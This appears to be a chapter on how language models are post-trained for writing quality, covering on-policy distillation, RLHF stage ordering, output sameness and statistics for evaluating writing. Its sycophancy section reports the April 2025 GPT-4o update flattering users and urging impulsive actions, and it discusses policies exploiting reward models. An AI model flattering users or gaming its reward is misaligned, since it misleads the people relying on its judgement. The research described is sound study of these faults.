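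Xiaomi introduced the current way of combining specialists, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, with MiMo-V2-Flash. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model on millions of examples whose answers were written by its own specialised models. It then trained specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In the last stage, a general *student* model wrote answers to prompts from all these fields. The specialist in each prompt's field acted as the *teacher*, and Xiaomi trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each word the student had written.

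DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4, and writes the loss as

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. In practice, the student learns from whichever teacher suits the prompt. The KL divergence is the same quantity as the penalty in RLHF, with a teacher in place of the reference model. Here it is the whole objective, and it pulls the student towards the teacher.

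Xiaomi and several other developers estimate this loss from the tokens that the student actually wrote. Each token $y_t$ gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the student's letter to Anna contains the word "Martin", to which the student gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.6. The advantage is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, so training makes the word more likely. A few words later, the student writes "At", the first word of "At least he isn't in pain any more". The student gave "At" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, so the advantage is $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$ and training makes the word less likely. When the student and teacher give a word the same probability, the advantage is zero.

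*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes distillation as a one-line change to GRPO. GRPO gives every token in a letter the same advantage, so a tactless sentence in an otherwise good letter gets the same credit as the rest, whereas distillation gives separate feedback on each token. Distillation also doesn't need to compare several answers to the same prompt, and *GLM-5* used only one answer per prompt. However, the teacher's probabilities don't measure quality, so if the teacher tends to put prayers in condolence letters, the student will learn to do so too.

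DeepSeek found that an estimate based only on the sampled tokens was noisy and often made training unstable. It therefore compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries. This takes more memory and computation but gives a steadier signal.

The direction of the KL divergence could matter for tasks with several good answers. Suppose a teacher writes the warm letter half the time and the frank letter half the time, and the student writes only the warm one. The loss above is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69, a fairly mild penalty for never writing a frank letter. The divergence in the other direction, which averages over the teacher's letters, is infinite. Both are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, but a student that can't match it exactly is more likely to drop some of the teacher's styles under the loss that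 DeepSeek and Xiaomi use. *Micius-Flash* (2026) calculates the divergence in the other direction at each token, keeping the teacher's 32 most probable tokens separate and grouping the rest.

### What happens to writing in the merger

Neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek lists a writing specialist among its example teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise names experts in mathematics, coding, agents and instruction following. It says developers must decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers conflict. An instruction-following teacher might favour the shortest version of Anna's letter that meets the request, and the developer has to decide whether that is the right teacher.

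Xiaomi trained helpfulness and safety during the reinforcement learning that came before the merger. A model judge marked answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers. Xiaomi's results from before and after distillation show what then happened to different skills:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
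| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

In mathematics and programming, the student scored slightly higher than its teachers, which is possible because Xiaomi also adds ordinary rewards for correct answers to the distillation advantage. In creative writing, no specialist was better than the student's own earlier version, and the merged model scored 3.9 points below that version. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* states that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain, but its results contradict this for writing and for web search, where the score fell 6.3 points below the best teacher's. The writing result comes from a single test without a margin of error, but it suggests that training a model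 on writing and then merging in specialists in other domains may weaken its writing.

A frozen copy of the student can serve as one of the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* describes the copy used for a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5, as an anchor on prompts where the other teachers would pull the student toward unfamiliar outputs. Such a copy can help the student keep its writing style but can't teach the student to write better.

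DeepSeek trains for subjective quality only in its specialist models. They go through SFT and then GRPO, and on tasks that are hard to check, the model grades its own answers against rubrics. DeepSeek then distills the specialists into one model, instead of ending with a mixed round of reinforcement learning as it did for its previous model. No preference stage follows, so distillation has to preserve whatever the specialists learned about tone.

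Teachers also have to be compatible with the student. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert reads out NVIDIA's account of merging more than ten teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra. Teachers whose training had differed substantially from the student's didn't combine well with it, probably because the student's answers were unlike anything those teachers would write. NVIDIA had this problem because it had developed the teachers and the student in parallel.

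Some developers don't use on-policy distillation. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 from three specialist models by fine-tuning one model on their written answers, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning. Timbers says it isn't clear how much better on-policy distillation is than this simpler method.

### Late stages for general quality

The GLM-5 team applies reinforcement learning first to reasoning, then to agent tasks, and then to general tasks such as writing, role-play and translation. The general stage has three aims. *Foundational correctness* means removing factual errors, faulty logic, clumsy language and misread instructions. *Emotional intelligence* means sounding empathetic, perceptive and natural. *Task-specific quality* covers what makes an answer good, not just correct, for a particular kind of request. The team treats correctness as a prerequisite because a polished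 answer can still mislead.

The team combines three kinds of reward because each has a different weakness:

- *Rules* are precise, but can only check things like whether the letter is under 150 words.
- *Outcome reward models* score the finished answer. They are efficient and consistent, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns that they happen to favour.
- *Generative reward models* are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

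Combining them is sensible, although *GLM-5* doesn't describe how the team weights them. Experts' answers also enter at this stage, as anchors of style.

Running the general stage after the others protects its results from damage by later reinforcement learning, but it can damage skills learned in earlier stages. The GLM-5 team therefore ends with distillation to recover lost skills. The teachers are versions of GLM-5 saved at the end of earlier stages, and the prompts come from the data used in those stages. Xiaomi and DeepSeek instead use distillation to combine models that they trained separately.

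Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning uses preferences both early and late. A generative reward model scores answers throughout the stage that covers 21 kinds of task, alongside automatic checks for mathematics and code. Software engineering follows as a separate stage because those tasks take much longer to run. The last round uses only RLHF. NVIDIA also trained the reward model to apply written principles, so that the team could steer the policy on sensitive subjects such as safety.

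NVIDIA found that a single stage of SFT made this model much worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The usual loss counts every token equally, so a worked solution of 5,000 tokens has 200 times the influence of a 25-token condolence letter. NVIDIA therefore added a second stage that first averages the loss within each conversation, which gives the solution and the letter equal weight.

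### Instruction following and RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues trained instruction following before running RLHF because instruction-following training could lower preference scores, while their RLHF had almost no effect on instruction following. They could therefore improve instruction following as much as possible, then use RLHF to recover the preference scores.

This worked only when the team restricted RLHF to *thinking mode*, in which Nemotron-Cascade 2 reasons in writing before it answers. The model also has a mode in which it answers directly. Running RLHF in both modes helped training converge and slightly raised some scores, but it damaged instruction following so much that the model couldn't fully recover its earlier gains. The team doesn't give figures for the damage or explain it. One possible reason is that, without written reasoning, the model can't check a draft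 against the instructions, so training it to give pleasing answers does more harm.

Distillation comes between the early stages and RLHF and uses three teachers. The first is the model after SFT, which was already strong in mathematics. The second is a copy that went through RLHF directly after SFT, and the third is the model from the end of the mixed-task stage. In a separate comparison, 52 steps of distillation raised the creative-writing score to 71.0, about what RLHF reached after 160 steps.

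Yang and colleagues present this as a large gain in efficiency, but the 52 steps don't include training the RLHF teacher. Distillation is a fast way to copy a preference that some model has already learned, but it doesn't remove the need for judges.

Three more training stages follow RLHF, covering long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. The finished model scored 78.7 for creative writing, so these stages don't seem to have undone the earlier gains.

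### Do human exemplars and DPO still have a place?

In the Interconnects conversation, recorded in June 2026, Lambert says almost every part of the InstructGPT recipe has gone out of use in four years. As far as public accounts show, developers no longer use many human-written exemplars for SFT. He expects some human preference data remains, but guesses that machine-generated data now has a much bigger role. Reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

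The SFT data for recent models supports this. NVIDIA used an OpenAI model to generate 4.9 million answers with written reasoning for Nemotron-Cascade 2's ordinary chat data. But JD.com still includes some answers written by human annotators, and the GLM-5 team brought experts' answers back after SFT.

Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1. Lambert suggests that DPO helps most when a developer fine-tunes on answers from somebody else's model. Those answers differ a lot from what the developer's own model would write, and SFT on them leaves flaws that DPO can correct. A laboratory that generates SFT data with earlier versions of its own model has fewer of these flaws to fix. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he doesn't offer a test of it.

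Timbers suspects that some of the changes follow fashion more than careful experiments. He points to Nemotron 3 Super, where a traditional RLHF stage brought large gains after such stages had fallen out of favour elsewhere. He also recalls two 2026 reports that disagreed about *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are during training. One recommended lowering it as training progressed, and the other recommended raising it.

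Lambert's suspicion is hard to dismiss because few developers train the same model with and without a given stage, and even fewer ask people to compare the resulting writing. He adds that the recipes may be more alike than they look, because each laboratory chooses which parts of its work to describe.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

None of the 2026 recipes in Lambert and Timbers' survey comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI described the full order of stages for InstructGPT, but the survey has no comparable account of OpenAI's later models or of any Google model. For closed models in 2024, it records only that developers used many stages of RLHF.

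Anthropic releases each major model with a *system card*, a long document about the model's abilities and safety. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It also has a section on crowd workers, as does the card for Claude Opus 5, so paid workers presumably still contribute. A list of data sources doesn't show the order of the stages, such as whether preference training comes before or after training on code.

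OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave, not how the company trains it. Lambert says the hardest thing to learn from the big laboratories is how they divide computing power between the base model and post-training, because that would reveal where they expect progress. Most of the public evidence about the order of stages therefore comes from developers who release their models openly, and the strongest closed models may be trained quite differently.

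### Choices for a small team

A small team that wants a model to write better letters can start from an open model that has already been post-trained, fine-tune it on a few hundred or a few thousand excellent examples, and then train it with DPO on pairs of its own answers. Lambert thinks DPO still works well for getting a recipe started with limited computing power. He doubts that a recipe built around large-scale reinforcement learning is useful for models the size of Olmo 3, which has at most 32 billion parameters.

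If the team has a reward model it trusts, it can use Meta's method and repeat the cycle, with the improved model writing new answers each time. This provides some of the benefit of online training without the infrastructure it requires.

Some teams can run full RLHF, but judging the answers can take a lot of compute even when the stage has few steps. Nemotron-Cascade 2's RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, but Yang and colleagues compared every pair of answers, which took about 460,000 written assessments from a very large reward model. A smaller judge, or the circle of comparisons that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, would take much less compute.

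If the letters must also meet strict requirements, such as a word limit, Yang and colleagues' experience suggests training the model on those first and on preferences afterwards. The team should test the model's older skills after every stage and keep a copy of each version. If a stage damages those skills, a saved copy can serve as the teacher for distillation, and it will share the student's vocabulary and much of its training. Distillation in Nemotron-Cascade 2 typically converged within 40 to 50 steps.

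Timbers warns that he has often seen recipes collapse because people changed too many things at once. A small team has an advantage here because a small model takes little enough compute to train twice. The team can run two stages in both orders and have readers compare the letters blind.

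## Flattery and sameness after preference training

Most of the recipes in the last section reward a model, at some stage, for answers that people or a reward model rate highly. After this training, models often agree with users too readily and give less varied answers to the same request.

### How raters' approval becomes flattery

Suppose the sender drafts a letter to Anna that includes "At least he isn't in pain any more", and asks a chatbot whether the letter is tactful. A flattering reply would call the letter beautiful instead of making the useful suggestion to cut that line. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement.

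Flattery starts with the raters. Some may choose the reply that agrees with the user because it feels more supportive, and others because they share the user's mistake. A reward model trained on their choices scores agreement slightly higher, and reinforcement learning then makes agreeing replies more common.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect, as with the judges who split six to four between two letters. If raters choose the reply that agrees with the user 55% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.2. But if the policy agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training, the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ agrees with them 76% of the time. A policy that started at 1% would end at only 7%, so training does the most harm where the model was already unsure.

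Shapira and colleagues prove that how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough to predict whether training will make a model more sycophantic. Under weak training, the outcome depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average is −0.28, so weak training would make the model less sycophantic. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can reverse this.

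To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to an SFT model's replies. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart.

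These experiments used factual questions, so the results may not apply to matters of taste. They also tested reward models, not the chatbots people use. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that sycophancy persisted in frontier models, but we can't tell from it how sycophantic the leading models of late 2026 are.

The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false view. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the gap and keeps the policy at 30%. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the ordinary RLHF policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false views, and nobody can say for certain that the sender's opinion of their own letter is false.

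Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the reply. PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages, whereas HelpSteer3's judges rated replies to other people's. Chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button are also judging replies to their own messages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

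The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users try the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong call.

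The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because users often like flattery, and the tests measured much the same approval that the new reward was already increasing.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new models early.

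OpenAI's explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' theory but is hard to check, because the company doesn't disclose how much weight the thumbs ratings had or describe retraining the model without them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a published standard wasn't enough to prevent it.

### Measuring variety

Sameness is harder to notice than flattery, because a user who sees one good letter can't tell that thousands of other users are getting nearly the same one. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers.

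They can simply count the distinct answers. If a model writes eight warm letters, one brief letter and one frank letter, it has produced three kinds, but this makes the set sound more varied than it is. The *effective number* of kinds takes account of each kind's share $p_k$:

$$N = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

For these ten letters, $N$ is 1.9. An even split among the three kinds would give 3.

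Someone still has to decide which letters count as the same kind. To avoid this, researchers can use an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction, and close to 0 for most unrelated texts. For $K$ answers with lists $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the variety of meaning is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs:

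$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

If three letters have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their variety is 0.2. Averaging the same similarity over pairs of answers from different models measures how much the models' answers overlap.

Varied wording can hide similar content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories by a base model with stories by a version of Olmo 3 trained to reason. The trained model's stories scored higher on variety of wording (0.80, against 0.23 for the base model) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20, against 0.54).

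### How alike the answers are

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with SFT alone or with SFT followed by RLHF, and collected 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, and GPT-4 rated them higher.

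In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts. Increasing the KL penalty reduced both variety and quality.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

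As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too easy to exceed. Any two letters to Anna will look similar, however different their approach, because they share a subject, a form and several names. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original experiments. The sameness is therefore real, but smaller than the first comparison suggests.

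The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original study's models, and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. They also tested 15 newer models and found a river in 81% of the answers. Across twelve topics, the newer models' average similarity was 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported.

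Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might also choose that metaphor often.

### Three possible causes

Researchers call the loss of variety *mode collapse*. One possible cause is the training objective. In the earlier example of three letters, training with a weak KL penalty gave one letter 97% of the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising average reward pushes the model towards less variety, and the penalty only resists this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that common settings, including a weak penalty, tend to make training aim for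 a policy that concentrates probability on few outputs.

This sharpening occurs only when answers receive different rewards, and reward models may score even equally good answers differently. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality.

The second possible cause is that raters prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and model the reward, apart from a noise term, as

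$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for text that the reference model finds probable. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

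Suppose the three letters are equally good, and the reference model writes the frank one 50% of the time, the brief one 30% and the warm one 20%. The frank letter's share then rises only because it was already the most common. It reaches 66% if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and 95% if $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

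This is good evidence of a link, but equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised one may be both more predictable and more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, so a test of whether judges favour novelty has to hold quality fixed. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the sharpening could be much weaker than these values of $\alpha$ suggest.

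The third possible cause is shared training data. It would help explain why models from different developers resemble each other, since sharpening makes two models alike only if they already favour the same answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping sources or train on text generated by other models.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each stage in three versions of Olmo 3. The Think version learned from written reasoning by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and then learned from a broader set of answers, while RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. The table gives the share of the base model's variety of meaning that remained, averaged over 15 tasks:

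| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The largest losses came during SFT, before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Tülu 3, where variety in poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) concludes that SFT has no built-in bias towards sameness, and that whether variety rises or falls depends on the model and the data. This fits the earlier calculation that SFT reproduces the proportions in its exemplars. If one or two models wrote all the exemplars, the new model's outputs will be about as narrow as theirs.

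A developer could use the formula with $\alpha$ to separate the causes, because $\beta$ belongs to the objective, $\alpha$ to the raters and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ largely to the data. To isolate the objective, the developer could train at several values of $\beta$ with a reward from a program that treats many answers as equally good. If variety still fell, raters' taste couldn't be the reason. To test the raters, the developer could ask them to choose between answers that experts had scored as equal, then train one policy on the resulting rewards and another on the same rewards without the bonus for familiar text.

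To test the data, the developer could change only the exemplars. Karouzos and colleagues come close to this, but Think and Instruct also differ in their starting points and preference pairs. Comparing base models from different developers would also help. If they already favour the river, preference training can't be the original source of the overlap.

### Remedies and their cost

Some remedies change the reward used in training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that a rare good answer earns more. Without a KL penalty, the policy should then produce answers in proportion to their rewards. For example, a policy choosing between two answers with rewards of 2 and 1 would produce the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time.

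This can be a problem when there are many mediocre answers. If one excellent letter has a reward of 2 and ten dull ones have 0.5 each, the model would write a dull letter 71% of the time. To prevent this, the developer would have to set the reward for dull letters close to zero. In their paper on KL-regularised training, GX-Chen et al. (2026) propose a different objective and report that it covers more of the good answers while keeping quality high.

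Another approach is to choose preference pairs for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting pairs. If eight warm letters and one frank letter all score well, the frank letter could become the chosen answer. The survey also describes methods that give unusual answers more weight or reward novelty and surprise directly. How much these methods reduce quality depends on how accurate the scores are. When a reward model overrates a rare, mawkish letter, a bonus for rarity makes the mistake worse.

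Users can also get more variety without any retraining. Zhang and colleagues' *verbalized sampling* asks the model for several answers, each with a probability. The idea is that a request for one joke brings out the most typical joke, whereas a request for a distribution brings out more of what the base model learned. In creative writing, this raised the measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of answers, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

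| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers when asked to list up to 100, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% compared with 92.4%.

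Zhang and colleagues found that asking for several answers at once lowered their quality, as scored by a model judge, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Variants that had the model reason first, or that spread the request over several turns, even improved quality in the larger models. The sender also has to read several letters and choose one.

Rewording the request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, and the researchers didn't test whether quality suffered.

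Raising the temperature is even simpler, but research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that it increases incoherence more than novelty. A developer can also add good human writing late in training, as the GLM-5 team did to make the model's writing sound less like a machine's.

### When one good answer is enough

A user who wants one good answer may lose very little when a model's outputs become less varied. Someone who needs a letter sends only one, and doesn't benefit from the others the model could have written. Karouzos and colleagues' results support this. In story writing, their measure of the effective number of different outputs fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in Think and Instruct, yet a model judge preferred those two models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

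Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of mistakes. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone.

The 97% result supports the argument less than it seems to, because a base model often fails to do what the user asked. The result shows that post-training improves stories, but not that stories have to become alike to improve. Many users also want more than one idea. Brainstorming made up 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues classified, and a user who dislikes the first suggestion gains little from asking again if the second is nearly the same.

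Sameness can also affect people who never used the model. If five of Anna's colleagues each ask a chatbot for a letter to her, each may be pleased with the result, but Anna could receive five letters that recall Martin's Sunday calls in almost the same words.

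## Evaluating answers that cannot be marked right or wrong

OpenAI's release tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o partly because none of them measured it. An evaluation measures only what it was designed to measure, so its designers make most of the important decisions before anyone counts votes. Suppose a team has trained a new version of its letter-writing model and wants to know whether the new letters are better than the old ones.

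### Prompts, judges and the question

The team needs requests that neither version saw in training, in roughly the proportions in which users send them. The overall result will be an average over those requests. If nine in ten ask for thank-you notes, the new version could win overall while writing worse condolence letters, so the team should also report results for each kind of request separately. For every request, it should use the first answer each version gives, because choosing the best of several would also test the team's selection.

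The judges should resemble the people whose opinion matters, because trained writers and general readers can reach opposite verdicts, as they did on prompted AI prose. For Anna's letter, recently bereaved people may be better judges than the people who would ask a model to write it.

If judges are asked only which of two letters is better, each must decide how much warmth, brevity and obedience to the sender should count. Asking about each quality separately is more informative. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, which combines the share of rubric criteria a model meets with separate comparisons of its analysis and its presentation. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, while Claude Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation. A team testing a new version of a model should choose its main question before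 it sees any results, or it will be tempted to report whichever one favours the new version.

Judges shouldn't know which version wrote which letter. Hiding the names may not be enough if one version ends every reply with an offer to revise the draft, so the team should remove such giveaways unless they're part of what it wants to test. It should also randomise the order of the letters, since NVIDIA's judges chose the second answer more often than the first.

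The way ties are counted can change a win rate a great deal, so a single figure can mislead. DeepSeek compared its V4-Pro model with the older V3.2 on 667 subjective search questions, such as requests for advice or recommendations. V4-Pro won 190 comparisons, lost 74 and tied 403. Its win rate is 28% of all comparisons, 59% if each tie counts as half a win, and 72% if ties are left out.

### How many comparisons to collect

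Suppose the new version wins 55% of the comparisons. Two equally good models could produce that result by luck, and luck matters less as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. For win rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ on either side of the observed rate. To exclude an even split, this margin has to be smaller than 5 percentage points:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

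A team that stops at 385 has only an even chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Half the time the observed rate will fall below 55%, and the interval will then include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team has to add 0.84 to the 1.96:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 785$$

The required number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| True win rate | For the interval to exclude 50% at that observed rate | For an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
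|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 97 | about 197 |
| 55% | about 385 | about 785 |
| 52% | about 2,400 | about 4,900 |

These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but judges who see the same pair of letters tend to agree. If four judges read the same 100 pairs, and the correlation between verdicts on the same pair is 0.3, their 400 verdicts give about as much information as $400/(1 + 3 \times 0.3) \approx 211$ independent ones. The team learns more by spending the same money on new requests, unless it wants to study disagreement.

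Splitting the results into categories can produce false differences. If two models are equally good and the team tests 20 kinds of letter at the 5% significance level, it should expect one kind to show a significant difference by chance.

### DeepSeek's Chinese writing tests

DeepSeek published unusually large tests of functional and creative writing with its V4 models in 2026. Functional writing covers everyday requests such as reports, emails and notices. For creative writing, the judges decided separately which model had followed the instructions better and which had written better.

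| Test | Opponent | Comparisons | V4-Pro wins | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional writing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,170 | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| Creative writing, instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,837 | 60.0% | 39.4% |
| Creative writing, quality | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,837 | 77.5% | 22.3% |
| Hardest writing prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 196 | 45.9% | 52.0% |

With samples this large, luck can't explain the wins over Gemini. Even the lead on creative instructions, which DeepSeek calls marginal, has a margin of error of less than two percentage points. Judging instruction following and quality separately was also useful, because a single question would have mixed them together. On classical Chinese poetry, the two models followed instructions equally well, with 24 wins each, but V4-Pro won on quality by 39 to 9.

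The results for individual categories are less certain. DeepSeek divides functional writing into 36 categories, and some have fewer than five comparisons. V4-Pro won 107 of 146 comparisons of emails and letters and lost 37, which is a clear lead. For advertising copy it won 109 and lost 98, a difference that could easily be chance.

On the hardest prompts, which involved complicated instructions or several turns of conversation, V4-Pro lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 102 to 90, with four ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide about four times in ten, so the result doesn't establish that Claude was better. It would take about 1,000 comparisons to show that a difference of this size was real. DeepSeek also reports results against Gemini only on the ordinary prompts and against Claude only on the hardest ones, so the reversal could reflect the harder prompts, the different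 opponent, or chance.

A bigger sample can't make up for unsuitable judges, and DeepSeek doesn't state whether employees, outside experts or language models judged the writing. It also doesn't state how many judges read each pair, or whether they knew which model had written which text. It is also odd that the judges declared only five ties in 2,837 verdicts on creative quality, compared with 403 in 667 for the search questions. Perhaps the instructions discouraged ties, or long stories differ more than search answers do.

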